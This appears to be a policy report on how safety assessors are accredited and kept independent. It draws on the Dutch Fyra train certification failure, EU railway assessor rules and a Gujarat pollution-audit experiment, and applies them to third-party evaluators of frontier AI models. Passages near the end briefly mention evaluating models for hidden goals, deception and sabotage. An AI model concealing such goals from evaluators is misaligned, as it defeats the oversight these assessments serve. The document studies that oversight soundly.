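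Four months later, the auditors saw welders there working on rusty parts. The supervisor had not noticed. AnsaldoBreda had already sandblasted and painted other bogies, so nobody could tell whether those had rust under the welds. The factory was also using measuring instruments whose calibration had expired. Lloyd's concluded that the Naples factory was not competent to build bogies to the required standard. AnsaldoBreda brought in outside experts, including a welding institute, and in June 2010 Lloyd's accepted that the company had solved the problems. Later audits found only less serious faults, and Lloyd's issued the production certificates in May 2012.

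The certifier knew that AnsaldoBreda had at one point failed badly, and it made the company correct the failure. Its auditors also noticed careless finishing, but Borger said this did not make them inspect more strictly, because they already considered their approach critical enough. Jonkers's team had seen workers ignore the procedures over several years, but the evidence does not show that the certifier knew how often this happened.

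The teams were separated to stop engineers from judging their own work, but the separation also kept the best evidence about the factory from the people certifying the trains. Lloyd's could have avoided this without mixing the teams if its certifying team had formally asked the leasing company for its inspection reports. An unrelated certifier could have made the same request, and would have needed to, because it would not have known what Jonkers saw either.

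### The inspectorate's supervision of Lloyd's

The Dutch inspectorate, now called the Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate, designated and supervised certifiers, and also authorised trains based on the certifiers' certificates.

The inspectorate neglected its duty to supervise the certifiers. Its 2001 plan was to visit every certifier at least once every eighteen months. It audited NedTrain Consulting in August 2005 but did not audit Lloyd's Register Nederland until September 2010. The inspector-general, Ms Thunnissen, told the committee that there should have been visits and that nobody really knew why there had been none.

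By 2010 Lloyd's needed a new designation and could not document that it met the required European standards. Another sister company, Lloyd's Register Quality Assurance, audited it and wrote a report to support the application. The inspectorate then did its own audit, found three limited shortcomings and renewed the designation for five years. It sampled two projects but did not look specifically at the Fyra.

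The inspectorate was also lenient about independence. The standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, requires a Type A body to be independent as an organisation, but requires a Type C body only to separate the individuals involved. The inspectorate accepted Lloyd's although it met only the Type C requirements. From late 2012 Lloyd's sought accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council for assessments under Regulation 352/2009. The council applied the same standard as the inspectorate, but refused because Lloyd's both certified and advised. If the inspectorate had read the standard as strictly, Lloyd's could not have held both roles on the Fyra. Belgium and France did not let certifiers give advice, but England did, and Lloyd's later obtained a new Dutch designation by relying on the accreditation of its English sister company.

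### A check on paper

The inspectorate treated the Fyra like any other train, although it had never authorised a new high-speed train before. It gave the decision to a single inspector, Mr Van Herwaarden, who had long experience of the railway but had never handled a train authorisation. He carried out what he called a plausibility check, reading the documents and asking about the main risks. Four colleagues and a lawyer reviewed his work, but nobody from the inspectorate examined a train as part of the authorisation.

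He received several warnings. AnsaldoBreda's difficulties with its trains for Denmark were well known, and he told the committee that he had done nothing with that information. In April 2012 two colleagues sent him an internet post about burnt circuit boards, software faults and problems with door locks, and one of them predicted "a drama". He considered this irrelevant while testing was still under way. The inspectorate's enforcement department had supervised test runs for years, but he did not consult it because the inspectorate kept enforcement separate from authorisation. When asked what risk this separation guarded against, he could not think of one.

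On 21 May 2012 the Belgian safety authority reported three problems from the test runs. The radio often failed as trains entered Belgium, the cruise control sometimes let the train go too fast at low speeds, and the emergency brake had a problem. Van Herwaarden judged that Dutch train protection would intervene if a train went too fast, which was a reasonable technical answer. But the inspectorate did not reply to the Belgians or ask Lloyd's about the faults. On the same day, although important documents had not yet arrived, it told the minister in a memo that it would authorise the train because it met the legal requirements.

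ProRail, which manages the Dutch tracks, considered the train safe enough to use in the short term but wanted a time limit on the authorisation. It had a list of thirteen faults in the onboard signalling equipment. Each had a workaround, but the driver had to carry out many of them. For example, the equipment did not monitor whether the older Dutch protection system was working, so the driver had to check before setting off. ProRail worried that a driver with too many extra tasks would eventually make a mistake.

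The inspectorate set no deadline because it wanted to issue permanent authorisations for each type of train, partly to spare applicants repeated paperwork and fees. When ProRail objected, the inspectorate wrongly argued that the law did not allow temporary authorisations. It later rejected the objection, saying that ProRail was not directly affected. Belgium authorised the Fyra only until 31 January 2013, so AnsaldoBreda had to make improvements by then to get a new authorisation.

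### The committee's verdict and the defence

The committee described "a disillusioning picture" of how the Fyras were admitted. It found that neither the certification and authorisation system nor the way it was applied protected safety sufficiently, and that the system had "fundamental design flaws". It called the inspectorate's conduct "unacceptably minimalist" and its naive trust in the certifier impermissible. The audits had failed because they did not reveal that AnsaldoBreda's quality management was inadequate in practice.

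The committee found "an appearance of conflicts and entanglement of interests" in Lloyd's several roles, but did not find that a conflict had changed a certificate. It blamed the inspectorate for unwise rules and said that a safety certifier's independence should be beyond doubt. It also thought the system was especially vulnerable because the manufacturer paid the certifier.

Borger maintained that Lloyd's had issued the certificates correctly. He argued that the law made the manufacturer responsible for every train it delivered, and that even ten visits a year would not have revealed every fault. He added that the operator was a further safeguard, since it had to test, check and maintain its trains. He understood why Lloyd's arrangements made it look partial to outsiders but denied that it was. He said a consultant's study for the government had reached the same view about the Fyra.

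He also said that Lloyd's shared its staff because there was too little certification work to keep a full team of specialists busy, and because engineers judged trains better if they had also designed or maintained some. Small certifiers in Belgium and France had to hire people from outside, he said, and the Belgian one often used staff from the national railway. A ban on advisory work may therefore leave a certifier formally independent but reliant on outside experts. Van Herwaarden likewise thought that a certifier's expertise mattered at least as much as some of the factors the accreditation council weighted heavily.

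Thunnissen defended the inspectorate's policy of "trust, unless", saying that in her experience people become defensive and make excuses when an inspector arrives full of suspicion. She accepted that there should not be even the appearance of a conflict, and promised to give this more weight at the next inspection of Lloyd's. She answered "The manufacturer, I hope" when a committee member asked who looked at each train.

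The certifier's defence is a convincing account of its legal duties but a weaker defence of the system because, as the committee itself pointed out, independent checks exist mainly for cases where a manufacturer does not meet its responsibilities. Lloyd's trusted AnsaldoBreda's quality system, the inspectorate trusted Lloyd's, and hardly anyone tested whether that trust was justified.

### Safety, reliability and procurement

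Stricter certification, with checks on every train, might well have caught the Fyra's assembly faults. Such checks would have done little to prevent the winter damage if, as NS believed, the design caused it, because every train had the same design. The European specification required the train to work in the region's normal weather but set no specific test for this. A Lloyd's specialist looked at where snow might get in and found nothing unusual. Borger said such weather had not occurred in three years of test runs, although a committee member noted that there had been only eight centimetres of snow.

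The cause remained in dispute. AnsaldoBreda blamed the operator for misusing the trains and preparing them poorly for winter, while NS blamed the design and construction. Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy hired by NS, found that the structure at the ends of the train was "flawed in many aspects of its design". If Mott MacDonald was right, the certifier needed to use the kind of judgement expected of an AsBo, because a train could meet a loosely worded requirement and still lose its plates in the snow.

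Many of the other complaints were about breakdowns, crooked stickers and flaking paint. Borger considered these a matter between AnsaldoBreda and its customer, since a NoBo checks only legal requirements. But finish and safety were less separate than he suggested. The loose door and the torn cable also came from careless assembly, so untidy work gave the certifier a reason to look more closely at parts that did affect safety.

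NS was responsible for the procurement failures. It had no experience with AnsaldoBreda, yet it accepted a timetable many months shorter than usual for a new type of train, which it had worked out backwards from the date its right to run the service began. Later, under pressure to start, it took over trains that the authorities had not yet admitted to service and that did not meet the contract, which gave AnsaldoBreda less reason to finish the work. It also began the international service without keeping the old trains in reserve. Even a perfect certifier could not have corrected any of these decisions, so passengers would still have waited years for the Fyra and had no replacement when it failed.

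### The government's answers and the European reform

In June 2013 the junior minister for infrastructure, Wilma Mansveld, told parliament that the inspectorate could check only the documents and had to authorise a train if they were in order. The committee later called this incomplete and, strictly speaking, incorrect. European law discouraged authorities from repeating a certifier's work, much as it now protects an AsBo's report, but it let them question a certificate if they had justified doubts. Borger and Van Herwaarden testified that the inspectorate had been free to look at the trains.

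An audit that Mansveld commissioned concluded in January 2014 that the procedure provided sufficient safeguards for train safety, but that the inspectorate had not supervised Lloyd's enough. She accepted its findings. By June 2015 she had reported that the inspectorate was supervising certifiers more closely and had formally separated the staff who authorised trains from those who enforced the rules. That month she told the committee she still believed the safeguards were sufficient. The inspectorate's own follow-up report described an authorisation process without any risk analysis, in which inspectors relied on the certifier's judgement. The committee feared that the inspectorate would now intervene even less.

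The European Union was meanwhile changing who authorises trains. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 17 June 2015, which led to Directive 2016/797. ERA now authorises cross-border trains, so the Dutch and Belgian authorities could no longer issue authorisations with different time limits for a new Amsterdam–Brussels train. The committee had been wary of the proposals because it expected them to reduce the influence of national inspectorates and make it harder for the Dutch parliament to change the system.

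Moving the decision to ERA did not address the weak factory audits. Since June 2011, the specifications for new passenger trains had required a certifier to audit the manufacturer only every two years. Under that rule, the Fyra's production between 2007 and 2011 could have had as few as two or three regular audits.

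## Who should decide that an assessor is competent?

The Dutch railway inspectorate accepted Lloyd's Register as a certifier, while the Dutch Accreditation Council applied the same standard and refused to accredit it. Clients are often no better able to judge an assessor's competence. Network Rail, which was new to ETCS, lacked much of the expertise needed to judge its ISA on the Cambrian lines.

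Under EU law, a national accreditation body or a recognition body decides whether an AsBo is competent. The European Commission (2013) added this scheme to avoid differences between member states.

### What an AsBo has to prove

Annex II of Regulation 402/2013 contains the criteria. An AsBo must meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, which covers topics such as impartiality, resources and internal management. These requirements are not specific to railways, so the European Commission added three kinds of competence that are. An AsBo must know the standard techniques of safety analysis, understand the parts of the railway that the change affects, and be able to check or audit safety and quality management systems. Jovicic calls the ability to check management systems crucial because an AsBo examines only part of the proposer's work. For the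 rest, it must judge whether the proposer's own controls can be trusted.

The choice of standard reflects what an AsBo does, which is to examine one proposer's risk assessment for one change and compare it with the process that the regulation requires. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and an AsBo certifies none of these. ISO (2026), which publishes both standards, defines inspection broadly enough to include an AsBo's work. The item inspected can be a process or a work procedure as well as a physical object, and the requirements can come from a regulation, a contract or a company's internal specifications. On that definition, an assessor who checks an AI developer against its own safety framework is also doing an inspection.

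Annex II refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 and "its subsequent amendments". A new edition appeared in March 2026. According to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guide from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, the new edition has stricter requirements on impartiality and independence, and accredited inspection bodies worldwide have three years to move to it. The regulation does not settle whether a whole new edition counts as an amendment. This will hardly matter for accredited AsBos after March 2029, because they will need to meet the new edition to keep their accreditation. It matters more for a recognition body, which works directly from Annex II.

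Accreditation bodies are trying to interpret the new text the same way. In July, European Accreditation, the association through which they evaluate one another, held a two-day training session on it for more than 80 people.

### Competence in one area at a time

An AsBo obtains accreditation for one or more specific areas: infrastructure, energy, signalling, rolling stock, traffic operation, maintenance and "system safe integration". A firm accredited only for rolling stock may not assess a new signalling system.

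Safe integration means fitting a change into the railway as a whole. An AsBo with this competence can check whether the companies involved understand the safety measures in the same way and have suitable methods and enough resources, and whether the risk assessment covers the entire system. Jovicic suggests that an AsBo could combine this competence with at least one technical area, so that a project needs fewer assessors. The fault on the Cambrian lines shows why the combination is useful. It lay in how the signallers' screen, the server and the radio block centre depended on one another, and an expert on any one of them could have missed it.

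The areas are still broad. "Signalling" covers both electrical relays and complex software, and the regulation does not list the engineering disciplines each area requires, such as telecommunications, real-time software or human factors. Jovicic explains that a group of AsBos working with ERA was to write more detailed requirements. Until a proposer has those requirements, it should ask who will do the assessment, because accreditation for signalling does not prove that a particular team can find a software fault.

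An AsBo may use outside experts, but it may not subcontract work in an area where it is not itself accredited, and it remains responsible for any work it subcontracts. A large consultancy therefore cannot win a signalling contract and pass the whole job to a small specialist whose work it cannot judge.

### From application to withdrawal

A firm that wants to become an accredited AsBo goes through these steps:

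1. It applies to the accreditation body of the state where it is established and names the areas it wants to cover.
2. The accreditation body checks the firm against Annex II, including its competence in each area.
3. If the firm passes, the accreditation body informs ERA, which lists the firm and its areas in a public database. Proposers can use the database to find an AsBo in any member state.
4. The accreditation body returns periodically to check that the firm still meets the criteria.
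5. If it no longer does, the accreditation body narrows, suspends or withdraws the accreditation, depending on how serious the problem is. It must report the change to ERA within a month.

Suppose an AsBo is accredited for signalling and rolling stock, and both of its signalling experts leave. The accreditation body can remove signalling from the firm's accreditation and let it continue to assess rolling stock. If the firm had hidden the departures and kept signing signalling reports, its integrity would be in doubt, and the accreditation body would have grounds to withdraw the whole accreditation.

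### Recognition

Each member state has one accreditation body, but it may have several recognition bodies or none. Accreditation is the preferred route under EU law, but a state may use recognition if it can show the Commission and other states how it verified the assessors' competence. The Annex II criteria are the same for both routes, and a recognition body must also carry out surveillance. Recognition lasts at most five years or, for an assessor inside a railway company, as long as the company's safety certificate.

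Recognition exists mainly for those internal assessors. A national safety authority already examines a train operator's safety management before certifying the operator. It can judge the company's internal AsBo at the same time, so the company doesn't need a second examination by an accreditation body. Jovicic sees no particular reason to use recognition for manufacturers or consultancies, which have no such certificate. Examining them too would leave safety authorities less time to supervise the railways.

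The disadvantage of this saving is that an authority which misjudges a company's safety management may also misjudge its internal assessor, and later it must normally accept declarations based on that assessor's reports. An accreditation body would provide a second opinion on the assessor.

A member state can also recognise its own safety authority as an AsBo. The authority must keep its assessments demonstrably separate from its other functions, and it may not assess changes in another state unless the two states have an agreement.

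### The price of avoiding accreditation

Under Article 12, a proposer may appoint an AsBo with neither accreditation nor recognition if other states will not have to accept the risk assessment, as with a change to a branch line that international trains never use. The assessor must still be competent, independent and impartial. The safety authority can agree to excuse it from other requirements of ISO/IEC 17020, which Jovicic describes as mainly administrative. Any other assessor that meets the same reduced criteria must be equally eligible.

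Article 12 does not state who should check that the assessor meets even these criteria, and it provides for no surveillance or peer evaluation. As a result, the assessor's report is not automatically valid in other member states. If the manufacturer later sells the same crossing equipment to a railway abroad, the new proposer needs another assessment, which could cost more than the first proposer saved. Jovicic wants assessors to list in their reports every requirement that the authority relaxed, and advises proposers to use Article 12 only in exceptional cases.

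An ISA who works only under the CENELEC standards, which require no proof of competence, is in a similar position. The ISA's client can accept the report on trust, but an AsBo that comes across the same report can reject it or ask for further checks if it cannot verify the ISA's competence, independence and methods.

In both cases, the law lets an unaccredited assessor work but does not require third parties to rely on its results. Accreditation is valuable to an AsBo largely because it normally obliges safety authorities and other AsBos to accept its reports.

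### What accreditation changed at the Cambrian assessor

Ricardo, the Cambrian assessor's successor, revised its methods to obtain accreditation from UKAS, tightening its checks on assumptions and evidence. According to RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), Ricardo said its assessors now also check more systematically that a project has identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards.

These checks address much of what went wrong in Wales. An assessor who asked for every assumption behind the signallers' check of their screen might have found that the check depended on separate data routes.

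However, this is Ricardo's own description. Better methods would also have solved only part of the problem, because an accredited firm with the same narrow remit could have left the requirements for the speed-limit software unexamined. Accreditation can show that an assessor is competent, but the client still sets the scope of the assessment.

### How well does the system work?

Jovicic (2018), in *Report on the return of Experience (REX)*, reviewed how Regulation 402/2013 was working. ERA sent questionnaires to 115 organisations, including all 65 AsBos then in its database, and received 38 replies. About 30% of the AsBos took part, although they were not obliged to. National safety authorities were obliged to take part, but about half sent nothing, and ERA had no power to compel them. ERA extended the deadline several times and finished the review in December 2018, seven months after the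 date set in the regulation.

The replies showed large differences between countries. Only a small minority of companies understood the risk assessment method well and applied it correctly. Most had difficulty with it, and in some countries nobody had applied it yet. This evidence is far from complete, because there were so few replies, and it is more about proposers than AsBos. But it suggests that an AsBo often has to examine the work of people who are unsure of the method, so an incompetent AsBo could do a lot of damage.

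Accreditation also affects only a small share of changes. Companies classed fewer than 5% of their changes as significant, and only those would reach an AsBo under this rule. Jovicic connects this low share to a shortage of experts in both railways and risk assessment. A company that cannot find such experts has an incentive to call a change insignificant and avoid the process. Stricter accreditation could strengthen that incentive if it reduced the number of available AsBos.

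EU law has added a check on NoBos above the national level. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) monitors them together with the authorities in each member state that appoint them, and reports its findings to both (ERA, 2022). Its *Provisions on auditing notified conformity assessment bodies* (2022) limit its audits to NoBos with recognition, since accreditation bodies already monitor the accredited ones. Lloyd's Register Nederland had no accreditation when the Dutch inspectorate renewed its designation in 2010. Under today's rules, ERA could audit a certifier in that position without relying on the inspectorate to notice a problem.

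### Reputation as a substitute

AI developers and their customers have no such database. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, explains that clients can hardly tell which firms can do the work. Staff may have impressive online profiles but have never tested the relevant kind of system. Large companies tend to turn to one of a few well-known firms.

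Reputation is of some use as a guide, because an assessor with many clients has more to lose from one dishonest report than it can gain from the fee. But Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, draws on experience with auditors and credit rating agencies to give several reasons why this incentive can fail. Outsiders may be unable to tell afterwards that the assessor failed. One client may pay so much that its approval matters more to the assessor than everyone else's. Some firms may even attract business by being known as accommodating.

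Assessors' mistakes are especially likely to go unnoticed in frontier AI. If an assessor overlooks a model's ability to help with a cyberattack and no attacker uses that ability, the assessor's reputation doesn't suffer. A competent assessor who reports uncertainty may look worse by comparison.

### Candidates for checking AI assessors

Several groups have proposed checking assessors' competence rather than relying on their reputation. The proposals differ in who would do the checking, and some would cover only a small part of what makes an assessor competent.

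| Proposal | Who would check the assessor | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No accreditation body | Minimum conditions for an independent evaluation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | National accreditation body | Ability to audit and certify AI management systems |
| UK government's plans | Possibly a professional body | A code of ethics and a skills framework |
| Licensing of IVOs | A state authority | The applicant's plan for certifying developers |
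| Fathom's profession | Accreditors of firms and individuals | Shared standards, most of them still unwritten |
| Brundage and colleagues' programme | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" | Standards with final government approval |
| Langenbucher's accreditation | Bodies like those that oversee EU notified bodies | Accreditation and independence requirements |

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and AEF-1, a new standard for their work that comes from evaluators themselves. The standard covers the terms of an evaluation, such as the assessor's access and its freedom to report. These terms matter a great deal, since even an excellent assessor will learn little without access, but an assessor could secure them and still run a bad test because it is incompetent.

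ISO/IEC 42006 is closest to the railway's system. It applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. National accreditation bodies can use it to check those certifiers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has organised its responsibilities and procedures for AI, but not that a given model is safe. AnsaldoBreda also had a certified management system, but inspectors in its factories found that people often ignored it.

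The UK government said in September 2025 that it wants to start with individual assessors, through a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. Professional certification may follow. Individual certificates would help a client see whether a firm employs qualified staff. They would be less useful for judging whether the firm gives those staff enough time or lets a sales manager rewrite their conclusions, so an accreditation body also examines the organisation.

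California's unsuccessful SB 813 would have had the state license IVOs based on plans that the applicants wrote themselves. This leaves room for new methods, but the licensing authority needs enough expertise to recognise a weak plan. If several states issued licences, a developer could look for an IVO licensed by the most lenient state. European rail has the same problem, and the bodies that accredit or recognise assessors there evaluate each other to try to reduce it.

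Fathom, which promotes IVO licensing, wants to build a profession with rules on conduct, standards of practice, accreditation and clear liability. It says financial auditing acquired these over decades, often after scandals, and argues that AI should not wait for scandals of its own. Brown would start with accreditation. Fathom also notes that some people understand audits and others understand how AI fails. This is a practical problem for any accreditation body, which would need both kinds of knowledge to judge an applicant. The people Fathom interviewed sell assessments or related services and would benefit from a larger market, although their complaints about the lack of common standards reflect badly on their own field.

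Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and with endorsements for specialities, which resemble the railway's areas of competence. A separate body, modelled on the regulator that oversees auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for studies of how good the audits are, and to publish the results. This would be a useful addition to the railway's approach, because regular surveillance shows whether an assessor still meets the criteria but not necessarily how many faults the assessor misses.

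### Can anyone accredit competence in an unsettled field?

An accreditation body can test a welding inspector's ability to find cracks, because engineers agree on what a crack is and which methods reveal it. AI assessors agree on much less. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to work out with every client what counts as a good result. Brown finds AI agents the hardest systems to test, because they can encounter so many situations. An outside auditor may have to test small components separately and then infer that the whole is probably safe, and could therefore miss a fault like the one on the Cambrian lines.

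In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network through which nine countries and the European Union work on measuring advanced AI, published guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. Its members' contributions show where judgement is still needed. According to UK AISI, the British state assessor, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which results would affect a decision. Another UK AISI account of the network's discussions lists questions that remained open, including what evaluators should measure first and how flexible a report template should be. Participants also noted that a score on a public benchmark does not always measure risk.

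Accrediting assessors too early could therefore do harm. It might commit them to methods that soon become obsolete, or shut out newcomers with better ideas. Customers might also take "accredited" as proof that an assessor can detect every important danger.

Rail accreditation offers a partial answer because it is not tied to a single method. The regulation specifies what an AsBo must assess and requires professional judgement, but lets the AsBo choose how to work. Even without agreement on the best test, an accreditation body could likewise check whether an AI assessor records which version of a model it tested, repeats uncertain results, employs people who know the subject and reports tests that failed.

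An accreditation body could also keep each area of accreditation narrow. It might accredit an assessor to test whether a model helps novices attack common types of computer network, but decline to accredit anyone to establish that a model has no hidden goals. To test applicants for the network-attack work, it could give them ten versions of a model with safeguards, having secretly weakened the safeguards in four. An applicant that identified all four without flagging any of the other six would have demonstrated some skill, whatever method it used. The test would not show whether the applicant could find weaknesses that nobody had thought to plant.

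The other safeguard is that every AsBo's report must clearly state its limits. An AI assessor could likewise state which conclusions fall within its accreditation and which rest on experimental methods. A developer might receive accredited findings on hacking and information security, and an unaccredited opinion on deception. Readers could then give the opinion less weight without dismissing the whole report.

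This answer works better for familiar risks than for the most worrying ones. Accreditation may not cover tests for deception and sabotage for years, so the public would have the least assurance where a mistake could do the most harm. Accreditation is still useful in other areas, provided developers do not present a partial check as a complete one.

There is also a shortage of people to do the accrediting, because many of those who can judge a difficult AI evaluation work for developers or rival assessors. An accreditation body could borrow them for individual examinations and exclude anyone with a stake in the result, but that might leave very few. It would also have to re-examine assessors more often than a railway accreditation body does, because an AI assessor's best test may be useless against next year's model. Recognition for as long as five years suits signalling engineers because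 their methods change slowly.

### The cost to small evaluators

Accreditation costs money even before an assessor finds a client. The firm has to document its procedures, keep records of training and conflicts of interest, and set aside staff time for the accreditation body's visits. Much of this cost is the same for a team of ten as for a firm of ten thousand.

Suppose accreditation costs an evaluator $60,000 a year in fees and staff time. If it completes two audits a year, it has to recover $30,000 from each. That is 5% to 10% of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic audit. A large accounting firm that completes twenty audits a year would need only $3,000 from each. Accreditation would therefore make the small evaluator's price less competitive, even if it has better scientists.

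A railway AsBo can justify the expense of accreditation because authorities across Europe must normally accept its report. An AI evaluator would get no comparable benefit, since no regulator or developer has to accept an accredited assessor's findings. If accreditation remained voluntary and this did not change, nonprofits with little money would have good reason to spend it on research instead.

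Joint work could lower the cost of accreditation. ISO/IEC 17020 does not treat outside experts as subcontractors when they work within an accredited firm's own management system. Biologists from a small laboratory could therefore join a larger assessor's team for one project without their laboratory needing accreditation. The larger firm would still need accreditation for biology, so it would have to employ or engage someone able to judge the biologists' work.

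A lighter route modelled on Article 12 would suit evaluators that want to work under their own name. They would have to prove competence, independence and impartiality, but could postpone some administrative requirements. Unlike Article 12, this route would need to specify who checks the evaluators. Evaluators would list in their reports the requirements they had not met, and a regulator could ask for more evidence before relying on those reports.

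## Can an assessor be independent of the company that pays it?

An accreditation body checks that an assessor is impartial as well as competent, but the assessor still has to win its own contracts. On the railway, its customer is usually the company whose system it judges.

The fee creates the most obvious pressure, because an assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset the client. Other business with the client can be worth more than the assessment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An assessor may also have a stake in the result, such as shares that would lose value if the company had to delay a product. Finally, an assessor that helped build the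 system would have to criticize its own work to report a flaw.

A remedy for one of these threats may not address the others. If the state paid an engineer to assess signalling software she had helped write, she would have no reason to please the manufacturer, but she would still be a poor judge of the software.

### Type A, B and C bodies

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into three types according to their distance from what they inspect.

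A Type A body is a third party. It does not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, and neither does the company it belongs to. An example is a firm that assesses signalling for manufacturers and railways and has no other business with any of them.

A Type B body is a separate part of an organisation that makes or uses the kind of items it inspects, and it inspects only for that organisation. For example, a train operator might have a safety assessment department that judges changes only to the operator's own trains.

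A Type C body also belongs to an organisation that designs, supplies or uses such items, but it may work for outside customers and need not be a separate department. It must ensure that nobody inspects an item they designed. An engineering consultancy would be Type C if some of its engineers designed signalling for one railway and others assessed signalling for another. The Fyra's certifier was a Type C body.

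EU law allows all three types to act as AsBos if they had no part in the system they assess. Jovicic adds that they must be free of financial pressure. He calls it crucial to allow Type C bodies because some fields of railway engineering have very few experts. He writes that competence may take priority over full independence where no fully independent expert is available.

Suppose only six engineers in a country understand a forty-year-old system for controlling points and signals, and four of them work for the infrastructure manager. A Type A firm could send an assessor who has never seen such a system. The infrastructure manager's own assessment department could send one of the four who had not worked on the change being assessed, and that engineer would probably find more faults. But reporting those faults could delay the company's project, and the company's managers decide whether the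 engineer is promoted.

Brundage and colleagues do not accept this compromise for frontier AI, as they consider a company's internal audit department too dependent to provide credible assurance by itself. Their stricter position is reasonable while AI has no equivalent of accreditation or recognition, because nobody outside the developer would check whether the department was really separate.

### Impartiality rules for notified bodies

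NoBos face stricter independence rules than AsBos. Under EU Directive 2016/797, a NoBo must be a third party. The NoBo, its senior managers and its assessors may not design, manufacture, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the products they assess, or represent anyone who does. The directive also forbids any activity, particularly consultancy, that may conflict with their independence of judgement. A NoBo must ensure that the work of its subsidiaries and subcontractors does not compromise its impartiality.

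Accreditation bodies have had to decide what counts as consultancy. EA (2020), their European association, considers an assessor that does research and development for a manufacturer on products within the assessor's field of accreditation. EA classes this work as product development, which goes beyond consultancy, and treats it as forbidden.

The directive also bars a NoBo from tying the pay of its senior managers and assessors to the results of their assessments or to how many they carry out. A NoBo therefore cannot pay an engineer a bonus for each certificate, or even for each completed assessment, since the latter would reward haste whatever the result.

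Full separation has two exceptions. A body that belongs to an industry association can qualify as a third party if it demonstrates its independence and has no conflict of interest. For a few listed procedures, an applicant may use its own accredited in-house body if that body works only for the applicant and takes no part in designing, producing or maintaining the products.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* gives the Act's corresponding rules for AI as of July 2026. Like the rail rules, they ban consultancy that might conflict with a notified body's independence, but they also require the body to be independent of the provider's competitors. An assessor that earned most of its income from one maker of diagnostic software would therefore have trouble qualifying to certify a rival's product. Unlike the rail directive, the article does not explicitly forbid pay tied to results, although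 such pay would be hard to reconcile with the body's general duty to safeguard impartiality. None of these rules binds METR or Apollo Research when they assess a frontier model.

Both laws leave the choice of assessor to the client. A train manufacturer selects its NoBo and can select a different one for its next train. The directive's limits on pay apply to people, not to the firm's income. Suppose a NoBo earns €2 million a year from one manufacturer. Its engineers receive fixed salaries, with no bonus for approving a train, but they know that some of them may lose their jobs if the manufacturer leaves.

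The directive does make it harder to switch NoBos after a bad result. A NoBo that refuses or withdraws a certificate must inform the authority that appointed it and the national safety authority. It must also give relevant information about negative results to other NoBos that assess the same products. But a manufacturer can still avoid a strict NoBo from the start, and then there is no refusal to report.

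### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat produced strong evidence that this kind of pressure changes findings. It studied auditors who measured air and water pollution from industrial plants, most of them textile factories. The market worked much as it does for a NoBo, since each plant chose and paid an auditor that the state's pollution regulator had certified.

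*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

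The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for audits and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
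4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers later had independent engineers check some of those plants too. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, whereas the engineers found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

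Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones made large cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement cannot have come only from selecting better firms. This matters for accreditation, because the same firm, with the same staff and certificate, produced different findings depending on who hired it and who checked its work.

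The experiment cannot show how much each part of the system contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They expect the parts to depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with repeat measurements. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported that 39% of plants were just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the independent readings.

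Gujarat's regulator approved random allocation, preset fees and repeat checks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. A second engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again in a day, but a second AsBo might need months to repeat an assessment of new signalling, and two competent AsBos might honestly disagree. Some tests of AI models are easier to repeat, because another assessor can try the same attacks on the same version of a model and compare how often they succeed. An assessor's opinion that a model has no hidden goals would be much harder to check.

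Research on credit ratings provides similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### Who selects, who pays and who can dismiss

An assessor's independence depends on who can replace it as well as who pays it. The table compares five arrangements for frontier AI.

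| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer contract with disclosure | Developer | Developer, or the assessor's donors | Developer |
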